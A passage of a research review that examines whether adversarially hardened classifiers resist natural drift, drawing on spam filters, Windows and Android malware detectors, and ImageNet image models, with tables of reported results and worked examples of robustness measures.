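The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001 and then levelled off. The filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed quite accurate in all years, including those before their training year. The thesis plots these accuracies but doesn't list the values. It gives two possible explanations for the 2000 filter's poor result: there was little spam from that year to learn from, or spam changed drastically soon afterwards.

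The good results are hard to interpret because all the legitimate mail came from one American energy company, Enron. The thesis dates this mail to 2000 and 2001, and the same messages served as the legitimate class for every year, so a filter "tested on 2015" was tested on new spam but no new legitimate mail. This breaks the TESSERACT rule that both classes must come from the same dates. A filter could also do well by recognising Enron mail, and there are signs that this happened. The names "dave" and "daren" were among the ten strongest indicators of legitimate mail in a filter trained on all years. Names of character encodings were among the strongest indicators of spam, and Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda acknowledges that this may only be because the old Enron mail lacked them.

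The organisers of a 2005 filter evaluation faced a similar problem when they combined Enron mail with recent spam. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) reports that they altered the spam so that it seemed to have reached the same recipients through the same servers in the same period, and that no filter appeared to detect the forgery. The thesis avoided some of these clues by ignoring message headers, but it added features for each message's hour and weekday, several of which became strong signs of legitimate mail.

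For the thesis, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda also trained hardened filters, following Dalvi and colleagues. A simulated spammer knew the filter's weights and had a budget, usually 10, for adding or removing words at random costs between 1 and 3. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda mixed spam from all years, divided it into ten sets, and had the spammer attack each set in turn before updating the filter.

When the spammer removed words, the filter trained on all the earlier attacked sets did best. When the spammer added words, a filter trained on all the earlier unattacked sets did about as well as the hardened ones, so the amount of training mail seems to have mattered more than whether that mail had been attacked. Because each set mixed the years, neither result concerns drift. The thesis had both a hardened filter and 17 years of dated spam, but it never tested the filter on that spam.

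### What spam can show about benign drift

Spam is a favourable case for game-trained filters because much of its drift is in the direction the games assume. Colbaugh and colleagues followed a composite word feature through ten quarters from 2001 to 2003. Its average value in spam moved almost steadily towards its value in legitimate mail, which stayed nearly constant. *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense* (Colbaugh, Glass and Zage, 2013) reports the same pattern in 28 of 30 cases from two collections each of spam, phishing and malware.

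Spammers imitating legitimate mail would produce this pattern, but evasion may not explain all of it. The researchers examined the five most "significant" features in each collection. If those features separated spam from legitimate mail best at the start, almost any change in spam would tend to make the two look more alike on them.

Other studies suggest that a good deal of spam changes slowly or for reasons unrelated to filtering. Calais Guerra and colleagues describe Sullivan's analysis of the filter rules that 2,500 spam messages matched. A component that stayed constant over time held 70 percent of the information, and one that changed held 16 percent. Calais Guerra and colleagues also revisited Pu and Webb's finding that the use of HTML code to disguise words declined from the end of 2003. They connect the decline with SpamAssassin's rules against the trick, but those rules first appeared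 in 2004, after the decline had begun, so other filters or a change of fashion among spammers must have started it.

The Oregon thesis has a similar ambiguity. Words such as "Viagra", "free" and "money" dominated spam in 2000 and 2001. By 2015, the strongest signs of spam included "ru" and "shift_jis", a standard encoding for Japanese text. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda reads the encodings as an attempt at evasion, but they could equally come from spammers who had started writing to Japanese customers, which would be benign drift.

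A hardened filter's gain on archived spam therefore combines its resistance to evasion with any resistance to new products, languages and markets, and a single F1 or accuracy score cannot separate the two. Errors on legitimate mail would be more informative. Honest senders rarely write to get past filters, so a rise in the false positive rate over the years would mostly reflect benign drift. Neither Brückner and colleagues nor Colbaugh and colleagues report that rate by period, and the thesis could not measure it because its legitimate mail never changed.

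There is reason to doubt that Brückner and colleagues' filters would do especially well on that measure. At equilibrium, the simulated senders in the email provider's collection added 22.5 words to the average spam message and deleted 31.2, but added only 0.7 words to the average legitimate message and deleted 1.0. This is a realistic model of evasion, but it means that training prepared the filter for large changes in spam and almost none in legitimate mail.

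### Whether retraining would remove the advantage

Both groups compared only frozen filters, and several results suggest that the advantage would be much smaller against a filter with recent training data.

On TREC 2007, where the test mail was at most about three months newer than the training mail, hardening brought only a slight gain. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* used a shorter interval from the same collection. It trained filters on a sample of the first 5,000 messages and tested them on a sample of the next 5,000, about a week's mail at the average rate. Hardened and ordinary filters performed alike when no attack was simulated. A filter retrained every month would always have a similarly short gap, because its training mail would be only a few weeks old.

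The hardened filters' advantage also shrank with more training mail. It was largest with small samples when Brückner and colleagues varied the number of training messages from 50 to 3,200 in the email provider's collection. A working filter typically has more mail to train on. That collection grew by nearly 5,000 messages a month on average, more than the researchers used for training and tuning together. Hardening also took longer than ordinary training, up to 150 times as long with one of the two algorithms.

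In the Oregon thesis, a filter trained on a mixture of all the years was more accurate than any filter trained on a single year. This shows that an ordinary linear filter can recognise both old and new spam, at least when distinguishing it from Enron mail. But the mixture included spam from the test years, so the filter's accuracy is closer to an upper bound than to what retraining on past mail would achieve.

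Hardening could still be useful where labels arrive late or cost too much, and Colbaugh and colleagues present less frequent retraining as one of its main benefits. It might also help between updates, since a spammer can change a message within hours. Fawcett instead suggested updating filters faster than spammers can adapt, but a provider could do both by hardening the filter at every update. None of these spam studies compared a hardened filter with an unhardened one retrained on the same schedule, which would show whether hardening adds anything to regular retraining.

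## The view that hardening and drift resistance are separate: malware detectors

Antivirus companies retrain their detectors regularly, so malware researchers have good reason to compare a hardened classifier with an ordinary one retrained on the same schedule, which the spam studies did not do. Bošanský and colleagues made this comparison on two large collections of Windows programs and found that hardening added almost nothing. Their result supports the view that hardening and drift resistance are largely separate. A detector may become very good at recognising the altered files in its training data and still be no better at detecting malware in later months, because real malware has changed in other ways.

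Some competition organisers measure the two properties separately. Besides the drift contest mentioned earlier, the Android benchmark in *DeepTrust* has two tracks that rank detectors by how much deliberately altered malware they catch.

### Why altered malware may not resemble later malware

Adversarial training starts from known malicious files and looks for changes that mislead the detector. Drift often involves no change to any file. Suppose 90 percent of this month's malware belongs to family A and 10 percent to family B, and a detector catches 95 percent of A but only half of B, or 90.5 percent of all malware. If B grows to 60 percent of malware next month, the detector catches only 68 percent, although neither family has changed. Adversarial training would have made nine altered copies of A for every altered copy of B, so it would not have prepared the detector for B's growth.

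Other families are new. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, used Windows malware from a public daily feed. In each month of their 2024 data, 27 to 50 percent of the families had not appeared the month before.

Even when known malware does change, it may not change in the direction that training covers. For a linear detector with weights $w_j$, let $m_j$ be the monthly change in the share of malware that has feature $j$. The average malware score then changes each month by

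$$\sum_j w_j m_j$$

Adversarial training prepares a classifier with weights $w$ for the worst case, in which an attacker with budget $B$ lowers the score of malware by $B\|w\|_*$. Drift lowers the score that much only if malware happens to change in the most harmful direction and by the full budget. If a feature with a weight of 2 becomes 5 percentage points rarer in malware each month, the average score falls by 0.1 a month. Another feature with the same weight may stay just as common for years and cause no drop, although an attacker would have equal reason to remove either one.

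Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, used this sum to find the features responsible for drift. They trained Drebin, the linear Android detector, on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The average score of harmless apps hardly changed, but the average malware score fell steadily and crossed the decision boundary after about ten months. About 100 of Drebin's 465,608 features accounted for most of this decline.

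Angioni and colleagues then trained a version of Drebin that limits the weights of only these unstable features. It withstood the later years better than the original. This supports part of the argument from the political blogs, that limiting weights can slow a decline. But they chose which weights to limit from trends they had already observed, whereas adversarial training limits weights according to how much damage a hypothetical attacker could do.

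### Avast's test with regular retraining

Bošanský and colleagues published their study in 2024 but did most of the work in 2022. They used two datasets. The first was EMBER2018, a public collection of a million Windows programs, which they grouped by month. They trained detectors on three months of data and tested them on the next month, moving forward one month at a time for nine tests in all. The second dataset contained 3,679,159 files that reached Avast between July and December 2019, with about 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious files for each day. Here they trained on four weeks and tested on the fifth.

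The detectors were neural networks with 2,381 input features. To harden them, the researchers added copies of the malicious training files, altered with FGSM or with a variant of PGD that takes steps proportional to the gradient. They corrected impossible values, such as negative counts. Because they altered only malware, they included every harmless file twice to keep the balance between the classes unchanged.

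The hardened detectors resisted the attacks they had trained on, although the PGD-trained ones did so noticeably only when the researchers allowed more false alarms. Larger PGD steps might have given more protection, but they always reduced detection of later malware, so the researchers kept the steps small. This choice favoured hardening because they made it after seeing results on later data.

Even so, hardening brought little or no benefit on real malware from the next period. PGD-trained detectors did slightly worse than ordinary ones, by about 3 percentage points in their worst week. FGSM raised detection by 1.2 points in two months of EMBER2018 under a strict limit on false alarms, but lowered it by about 0.6 points on average under looser limits. The ordinary detector had room to improve on EMBER2018, where the upper bound was 5 to 12 points higher. It had little room on the Avast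 files, because it was retrained every week and already caught more than 95 percent of malware in most weeks at a target false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

Many of the missed files came from families that were hard to detect but did not change, so predicting change could not help detect them. Bošanský and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the 21 families in each dataset whose features had changed most between the training and test periods. They reduced the features to 100 and replaced a quarter of the malware in each training batch with examples from one of three sources. The table gives the average change in the share of malware detected, in percentage points, compared with ordinary retraining at a target false positive rate of 1 percent.

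| Source of the replacement malware | EMBER2018 | Avast files |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM alterations | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Predictions by a generative network | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period (upper bound) | +5.9 | +7.0 |

Bošanský and colleagues made the predictions with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Despite the name, these networks differ from adversarial training. The researchers trained them to turn a family's malware from one period into something resembling its malware from the next, then applied the same transformations to the newest files. They also applied changes learned from one family to other families, to imitate malware authors who copy each other.

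The generative predictions achieved 22 percent of the possible gain on EMBER2018 and 46 percent on the Avast files. FGSM achieved 9 percent on the Avast files and made detection worse on EMBER2018. In their best weeks on the Avast files, the predictions added 13 points and FGSM added 3.5. In the last Avast week, however, the detector trained on the predictions had three times the false positive rate of the ordinary one. Artificial malware can still be useful in training despite FGSM's poor result. Both methods added the same amount of it, and the examples modelled on how malware had changed before helped more.

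Bošanský and colleagues contrast their findings with the positive results for spam, but the experiments differed in how long the classifiers went without retraining. The spam researchers left their filters frozen, in some cases for years, whereas the Avast detectors were tested only on files at most a month newer than their training data. Hardening also helped spam filters little over intervals that short. The Avast study is therefore good evidence that hardening adds little to regular retraining, but it does not show whether hardening would slow the decline of a frozen detector. Ordinary detectors declined substantially without retraining. Those trained in July and early August caught only 60 to 75 percent of the Avast malware in some October weeks, when detectors trained in September caught more than 95 percent.

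### Frozen Android detectors from 2021 to 2024

McFadden and colleagues tested hardened detectors over a longer interval. Their dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10 percent of them malicious. All the apps came from Google Play and are labeled with their publication dates, which avoids some of the dating and sourcing problems of older collections.

The researchers trained seven detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them on later apps. To harden a detector, they ran 15 rounds of attacking it, adding the altered malware to its training data, and retraining it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the first month after training and for the whole test period of up to three years (A-AUT).

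| Detector | First month, ordinary | First month, hardened | Whole period, ordinary | Whole period, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| SecSVM (linear, with capped weights) | 78.7 | 60.8 | 24.7 | 32.2 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 83.3 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 79.4 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| RAMDA (neural network that first compresses its input) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 28.5 |
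| HCC (neural network that learns which apps are similar) | 82.3 | 81.7 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| DRMD (neural network that learns from rewards) | 76.8 | 65.9 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |

On average, the hardened detectors started 5.6 points lower but scored 2.8 points higher over the whole period, so they must have done better in the later months. The long-term score rose for four of the seven detectors and fell for the other three. Hardening with a different attack helped the same four, though the average gain was only 1.1 points.

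The choice of detector mattered more than hardening. Without hardening, DRMD had a higher long-term score than every hardened detector in the table. SecSVM also provides a rough check on Torkamani and Lowd's explanation for their blog results, because it limits its largest weights in a similar way. Without hardening, SecSVM did no better over the whole period than the ordinary linear SVM. However, a cap on the weights affects a classifier only if it is tight enough, and McFadden and colleagues did not vary the cap to see whether a tighter one would slow the decline.

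All these long-term scores are too poor for anyone to rely on the detectors, hardened or not. If 10 percent of apps are malicious, a detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of about 18. In related tests with three different feature lists, ordinary detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 36 percent of other malware from that year, 64 percent in 2022, 87 percent in 2023 and 95 percent in 2024.

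### Updating a hardened detector

Active learning is a more practical response to drift. Each month, McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors with the correct labels for the 400 new apps that the detectors had classified with the least certainty. This raised the ordinary detectors' average long-term score from 26.7 to 49.8, a gain about eight times as large as that from hardening.

But active learning did almost nothing to stop attacks, and it weakened detectors that had already been hardened. The table compares five ways of training. The attack success rates, also averaged over time, cover an attacker with full access to the detector and one who sees only its verdicts.

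| Training | F1 over the whole period | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary, then active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The training objective explains why protection fell. Hardening a detector once protects it against the alterations in the perturbation set $S$, but only for $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of the training year. Active learning brings $\mathcal{D}$ up to date, but the monthly batches contain only unaltered apps, so the updates do not train the detector to resist alterations. The detector may then rely heavily on a feature that identifies the new malware well but that an attacker could easily counter.

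Robust active learning updates the training distribution while still training against worst-case changes. Each month, McFadden and colleagues ran one more round of hardening on the newly collected malware and added the resulting altered apps to the batch, so the detector learned from both the original malware and versions an attacker might create. Its F1 was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary active learning, and the attack success rate stayed below 1 percent.

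These attack success rates are probably lower than they would be in real use, because the attacker's method was fixed in the training period and did not adapt to the monthly updates. In a separate test of the hardened detectors without updates, two attacks with full access succeeded 9.9 and 16.3 percent of the time on average.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that drift adaptation and adversarial robustness are "largely orthogonal", meaning that improving one does little for the other. Their results support this for detectors that receive updates. Robust active learning, which adds hardening to active learning, did not raise F1 above active learning alone, so any benefit hardening gave the frozen detectors was not measurable once they had recent labels.

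### Alterations missing from training

McFadden and colleagues found that hardened detectors remained vulnerable to deliberate changes of kinds left out of training. They hardened detectors using only half of the available kinds of alteration, then gradually gave the attacker the other half. Attack success rose from 8.7 percent, when attacker and defender had the same alterations, to 91.3 percent, when the attacker had them all. Supporters of the opposite view might instead expect hardening to make a detector stable in general, so that it resists these changes too.

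Li and colleagues also found that protection against one attack did not carry over to another. Their detector was already designed for drift. Each month they trained it on labelled programs from spring 2024 and 500 from the latest month, then tested it on the next month's malware. They hardened some versions against changes to the detector's numerical inputs and others against changes to the program files. The versions hardened against file changes always failed when the attacker changed the numerical inputs, and hardening against input changes gave no consistent protection against file changes.

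They also measured how much unaltered malware from the following month each version caught. None of the eight hardened versions beat the unhardened detector.

| Version | Malware detected in the next month |
|---|---|
| Not hardened | 70.3% |
| Input changes, small budget (three versions) | 66.6–69.0% |
| Input changes, four times that budget (three versions) | 57.5–60.1% |
| File changes, applied to the latest month's malware | 70.0% |
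| File changes, applied to older malware as well | 31.3% |

Differences of one or two points mean little, because the results varied by several points from month to month. But the larger perturbation budget clearly reduced detection of the malware that actually arrived. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to cover more of future drift by enlarging the perturbation set.

The version that caught only 31.3 percent was trained on altered copies of older malware instead of the originals. Li and colleagues explain that these copies resembled neither the old files nor the new ones. The detector had therefore trained on malware that nobody was using, which is the problem Bošanský and colleagues warned about.

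Unlike benign drift, an attacker looks for whatever training left out, so a detector that fails against a new attack may still cope with a new programming interface. These results do, however, undermine the idea that hardening gives a detector a general stability that would also protect it against drift.

### What makes hardening succeed or fail

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) examined why hardening works for some malware detectors and not others. They built a test framework called Rubik and used it to train more than 1,000 Android detectors, varying the data, features, model type and method of generating altered examples. They tested resistance to attacks and performance on unaltered data, not drift, but their findings help explain the uneven results above.

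The type of model had a large effect. With a budget of 100 feature changes, PGD-based hardening lowered the F1 of a linear SVM from 86.1 to 72.6. A deep neural network hardened with a budget of 80 kept its original F1 of 88.9. A linear detector has only one weight per feature, so correcting for one altered example can undo an earlier correction for another. A deep network can adjust different parts of its boundary separately. The detectors of McFadden and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Their linear SVM lost 8 points in the first month and gained nothing over the longer period, while DeepDrebin lost nothing and gained 4.3 points. However, DRMD, which is also a neural network, lost almost 11 points in the first month.

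Training with a small share of altered examples gave little protection, and a large share sharply reduced linear models' performance on unaltered examples. Neural networks tolerated larger shares and often became more robust as the share rose.

Hardening did less damage to clean performance when it used alterations that a working app could contain. When Bostani and colleagues hardened the linear SVM with realistic alterations, its F1 was 85.1, compared with 72.6 when they used PGD with the same budget. PGD can push examples into regions where no real malware could be, and a linear model trained to cover those regions may misclassify harmless apps. But hardening with realistic alterations did not always protect against other realistic attacks. One neural network hardened this way detected 63.6 percentage points more malware under the attack used in its training, but only 0.3 points more under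 another realistic attack.

The feature list helps explain when protection carries over. The 63.6 and 0.3 point gains came from Drebin's list, which is so long that each app has only a few of the features. Bostani and colleagues also used a much shorter list, in which each app has a larger share of the features. On the short list, a neural network hardened with one realistic attack gained 84.8 points against that attack and 86.0 points against the other. They counted how often each feature changed and found that the training attack and the later attacks had largely altered the same features, and that protection depended on this overlap. The smoothness of the decision boundary was a poor guide to protection, because a decision tree's protection fell from 58.1 to 18.8 percent when the budget rose slightly, although its boundary stayed about as smooth.

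If the same principle applies to drift, hardening should help when the features altered in training are also the ones that change over the years. The two sets probably overlap only partly. *DeepTrust* notes that training attacks on Android apps can usually add a feature safely, whereas removing one may break the app. Some of the unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list were typical of harmless apps and becoming more common in malware. Attacks that add features could imitate this change. Others were typical of malware and disappearing, and training that only adds features does not prepare a detector for their loss.

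Researchers could test this by calculating each feature's past trend, as Angioni and colleagues did, and comparing it with how often the training attack alters that feature. If overlap matters for drift too, the detectors whose training attacks most often alter the drifting features should decline most slowly.

### How far the three-year gain supports the opposing view

Supporters of the opposing view can point to the long-term results of McFadden and colleagues. Four of the seven detectors held up better for years after hardening, even though the attacks used were unrelated to forecasting. The random forest lost 1.5 points in the first month but gained 8.3 over the whole period. The researchers repeated everything with ten random starting points, and the four detectors' gains were statistically significant. They suggest that altered malware supplies new variants, which help a detector generalise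 as real malware starts to change.

However, part of the gain may come from a larger share of malware in the training data, because McFadden and colleagues added altered malware without adding harmless apps. Detectors trained on a larger share of malware tend to flag more apps, which can raise F1 when a frozen detector is missing most malware. Hardening raised DeepDrebin's score by 4.3 points, about as much as Kan and colleagues gained just by doubling the share of malware in its training data. The data and test periods differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but Kan and colleagues' result shows that a gain of this size is possible without adversarial training.

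A lower threshold for flagging apps could also explain the lower scores in the first month, when extra false alarms do more harm than good. Researchers could test this explanation by training the ordinary detectors on the same number of extra, unaltered malware examples, then comparing all detectors at the same false positive rate. Bošanský and colleagues kept the classes balanced, compared detection at similar false positive rates, and found almost no gain. But they also retrained regularly, so their result doesn't settle the question for frozen detectors.

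Even if hardening accounts for the whole gain, the gain may come from the adversarial part of the drift. McFadden and colleagues describe malware drift as "at least in part, intrinsically intertwined with the objective of evasion". Malware authors who changed their apps between 2022 and 2024 to avoid detection may have made some of the same alterations used in hardening. A hardened detector would then do better on later malware without handling new interfaces or the rise of a different malware family any better.

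The same mixture also limits the evidence that hardening and drift resistance are separate. Hardening could help a detector handle evasion but make it worse at handling benign changes, and the two effects might cancel out in a single detection rate. Harmless apps would show benign drift more clearly, but Angioni and colleagues found that the average score of these apps hardly changed in two years, so hardening had little decline to prevent among them. Li and colleagues had no dates for their harmless programs and assumed that these did not change, so their tests cover only drift in malware.

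Bošanský and colleagues' test on 21 malware families comes closest to isolating the changes that authors make to their own malware. All the families were already known, and the researchers chose them because their features had changed. Evasion was a likely cause of those changes, so if simulated evasion helped with drift in general, it should have helped here. But simulating evasion with FGSM lowered detection by 0.6 points on one dataset and raised it by 0.6 on the other, while examples based on the families' own past changes improved detection on both.

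## The view that hardening can make natural change worse: image classifiers

Photographs show benign change more clearly than malware does, because the people who take them are not trying to defeat a classifier. Hardened image classifiers have rarely done better than ordinary ones on new kinds of photographs, and in some tests they have done clearly worse. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* by arguing that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, a classifier that relies on grassy backgrounds to recognise cows may fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

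### Natural shifts and the role of time

Most of the evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million for training. Researchers train a classifier on ImageNet, then test it on images of the same classes from another source. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call the change natural if the new test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images, for instance by adding noise or running an attack.

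| Test images | How they differ from ImageNet | Role of time |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by a similar procedure | Collected later, but not to capture change over time |
| ObjectNet | Household objects that workers photographed at home, from varied angles | None |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust | Neighbouring frames of the same video | A moment |
| ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | Paintings, sculptures and sketches | None |
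| ImageNet-A | Photographs that one ordinary network had misclassified | None |

Natural shift also occurs when images come from a new place. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) includes two examples. A pet-breed classifier is applied to photos of dogs from another region, taken with different cameras, and a cancer detector is applied to tissue slides from hospitals that supplied none of its training images.

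None of these tests measures how a classifier performs over several years. Neighbouring video frames are taken moments apart, so little can change between them except the position of the camera and the object. The image results are therefore only indirect evidence about drift, but they are still relevant because differences like those tested can arise over time, as when a hospital replaces its scanner.

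### Effective and relative robustness

To allow for differences in clean performance, Taori and colleagues use two measures. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. From many ordinary models, they estimate a curve $\beta(a)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy $a$. Effective robustness is

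$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

and relative robustness compares a modified model $f'$ with the model $f$ from which it was derived:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose an ordinary model scores 76 percent on the standard test set and 64 percent on new photographs, while a hardened version of it scores 60 and 50 percent. Other ordinary models that score 60 percent on the standard set typically score 46 percent on the new photographs. The hardened model's effective robustness is therefore 50 − 46 = 4 points, which means it does better on the new photographs than is typical for ordinary models with the same standard score. Its relative robustness is 50 − 64 = −14 points, because the original model scores higher on those photographs. An engineer who expects the new photographs would do better with the ordinary model, which is right more often on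 both sets. A useful method needs a positive value on both measures.

### Two hundred models on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Of these, 86 included a measure meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. The researchers collected models that others had already trained, so the hardened models differ in design and budget.

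A model's accuracy on the standard test set closely predicted its accuracy on new photographs. For ordinary models, the fit had an $r^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Hardened models did not consistently do better than this fit predicted. Only models trained on much more data did so on several shifts, and their gains were small and uneven. The best of these, trained on a Google collection of 300 million images, reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

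Hardened models did better on video. For each labelled frame, the tests include up to 20 similar neighbouring frames and count an error if the model misclassifies any of them. This scoring takes the worst case over a set of small changes, much as adversarial training does. The hardened models' average effective robustness was 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But among models built on ResNet-50, where a direct comparison was possible, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Hardening made the models' answers steadier from frame to frame but no more accurate than the ordinary network's.

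A third result is that methods that need less computation than hardening can sometimes help more. On YTBB-Robust's labelled frames alone, which were collected differently from ImageNet's images, two hardened ResNet-50 models had an effective robustness of 6.4 points, but most hardened models showed no gain in relative robustness. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images, which lose some detail to make the file smaller, gave 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 points of relative robustness. This advantage did not appear consistently on other shifts.

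The main exception in favour of hardening is ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures. One PGD-trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness there. However, it also had components that remove noise from the network's internal signals, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gain. Hardening may help here because hardened models, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report, seem to rely less on texture, and a painted dog has a different texture from a real one.

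Taori and colleagues also asked whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts effective robustness to natural ones. The table gives the correlations across models not trained in the standard way. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Natural shift | Robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur | Robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
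| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, labelled frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, labelled frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Resistance to attacks was almost useless for predicting robustness to new still photographs, and on ObjectNet the more resistant models did slightly worse. The higher values for video frames do not show that making a model robust to corruptions would help there, because the models also differed in other ways. For example, accuracy on blurred or brightened images was among the better predictors of robustness to new data, yet training on such images helped little.

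### How training against an attacker can favour spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues studied a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from two groups of features. The core features determine $y$, apart from some random noise. The spurious features merely correlate with the core ones, so a model with perfect knowledge of the core features would give them no weight. If the features follow a normal distribution and the attacker's budget is $\epsilon$, the average squared error under the worst attack is

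$$\sigma^2+2c\,\epsilon\,\sigma\,\|\theta\|_*+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error without an attack and $\|\theta\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. Ordinary training minimises only the first term. Adversarial training also rewards small weights, and giving some weight to spurious features can be a way to get them.

A small example shows when this happens. It has one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The target $y$ equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first model uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second weights both features equally, (0.5, 0.5). Without an attack, the first model has an error of 0.01 and the second 0.035. The table gives their errors under attack for $\epsilon = 0.5$.

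| What the budget limits | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Total change (L1) | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Change to each feature (L∞) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Change to each feature, with the spurious one on a scale three times as large | 0.34 | 0.25 |

With an L1 or L2 budget, the attacker has to divide a limited amount of change among the features that the model uses, so the attack is weaker when the model also uses a spurious feature. With an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so using a spurious feature only gives the attacker another feature to exploit.

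This result depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If that feature takes values three times as large, the second model needs only a third of the weight on it to make the same predictions. A shift of 0.5 then does less damage, and the model that uses both features does better again. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in their calculations with five features. Reliance on spurious features grew with the attack budget for L1 and L2 attacks, but for L∞ attacks it grew only when the spurious features had the larger scale.

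If the two features in the example become unrelated, the second model's error rises from 0.035 to 0.51 even without an attack, while the core-only model's error stays at 0.01.

So spreading the weights, which seemed to help with the political blogs, can do harm if the features that gain weight are less durable than those that lose it. Knowing the attacker's budget does not help predict which features will last.

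Another experiment indicates that spurious features can make attacks harder. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR10 images in five of the classes a red tint and most images in the other five a green one, then trained classifiers without hardening and attacked them on test images with the same tints. The more reliably colour indicated the class, the more accurate the classifiers were under attack, and accuracy under attack improved by more than clean accuracy. Small alterations can't easily hide a consistent tint over a whole image, which makes the tint useful to a classifier trained to withstand attacks.

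The theory has two limits, both acknowledged in the paper. It assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of an object and its background but not of an object and its colour. It also describes the best weights for the whole distribution, not those learned from a limited number of examples.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) narrow the conclusion further in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They studied two-class classification instead of regression, and varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label and how cleanly each feature separated the classes. Training on data with small L∞ alterations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when that feature predicted the label only moderately well. The benefit remained when the spurious correlation was very strong, if the core feature separated the classes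 more cleanly. When the spurious feature was both highly reliable and easier to learn, training with either L2 or L∞ alterations did harm. They confirmed these results only on artificial data with two features, because it is hard to measure how cleanly features separate the classes in real images.

### Tests of reliance on backgrounds

To test the explanation on real networks, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 hardened ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same networks. The hardened models covered two network sizes and ten budgets (five L2 and five L∞), with one model for each size and budget.

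ImageNet-9 contains photographs in which researchers have cut out the object and pasted it onto another background. One version uses a background from another image of the same class, and the other uses one from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a model depends on the usual background. Nine of the ten L2-hardened models and five of the ten L∞-hardened models had a larger difference than the ordinary models. Random backgrounds removed 18.9 percent of the accuracy of a ResNet-50 hardened with the largest L2 budget, compared with 9.7 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50.

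The results on Waterbirds are similar. In its training images, 95 percent of land birds appear over land and 95 percent of water birds over water. The researchers kept each network's features and trained only a final layer on these images. All the L2 models and six of the ten L∞ models lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts when the background did not match the bird. These gaps tended to grow with the perturbation budget.

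These tests fit the theory well, including its distinction between L2 and L∞. But the heavily hardened networks were also much less accurate in general. The ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget classified 56 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76 percent for the unhardened version. Any network that recognises birds poorly, hardened or not, may rely more on the background. Comparing each hardened network with an unhardened one of equal accuracy would separate the effect of hardening itself from that of low accuracy.

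The same problem weakens the evidence from ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy and found a lower ratio for the hardened models. Hardening hardly changed the ratio on ImageNet-C, where corruptions such as noise and blur leave the link between object and background intact. They conclude that hardening does harm specifically when spurious correlations break.

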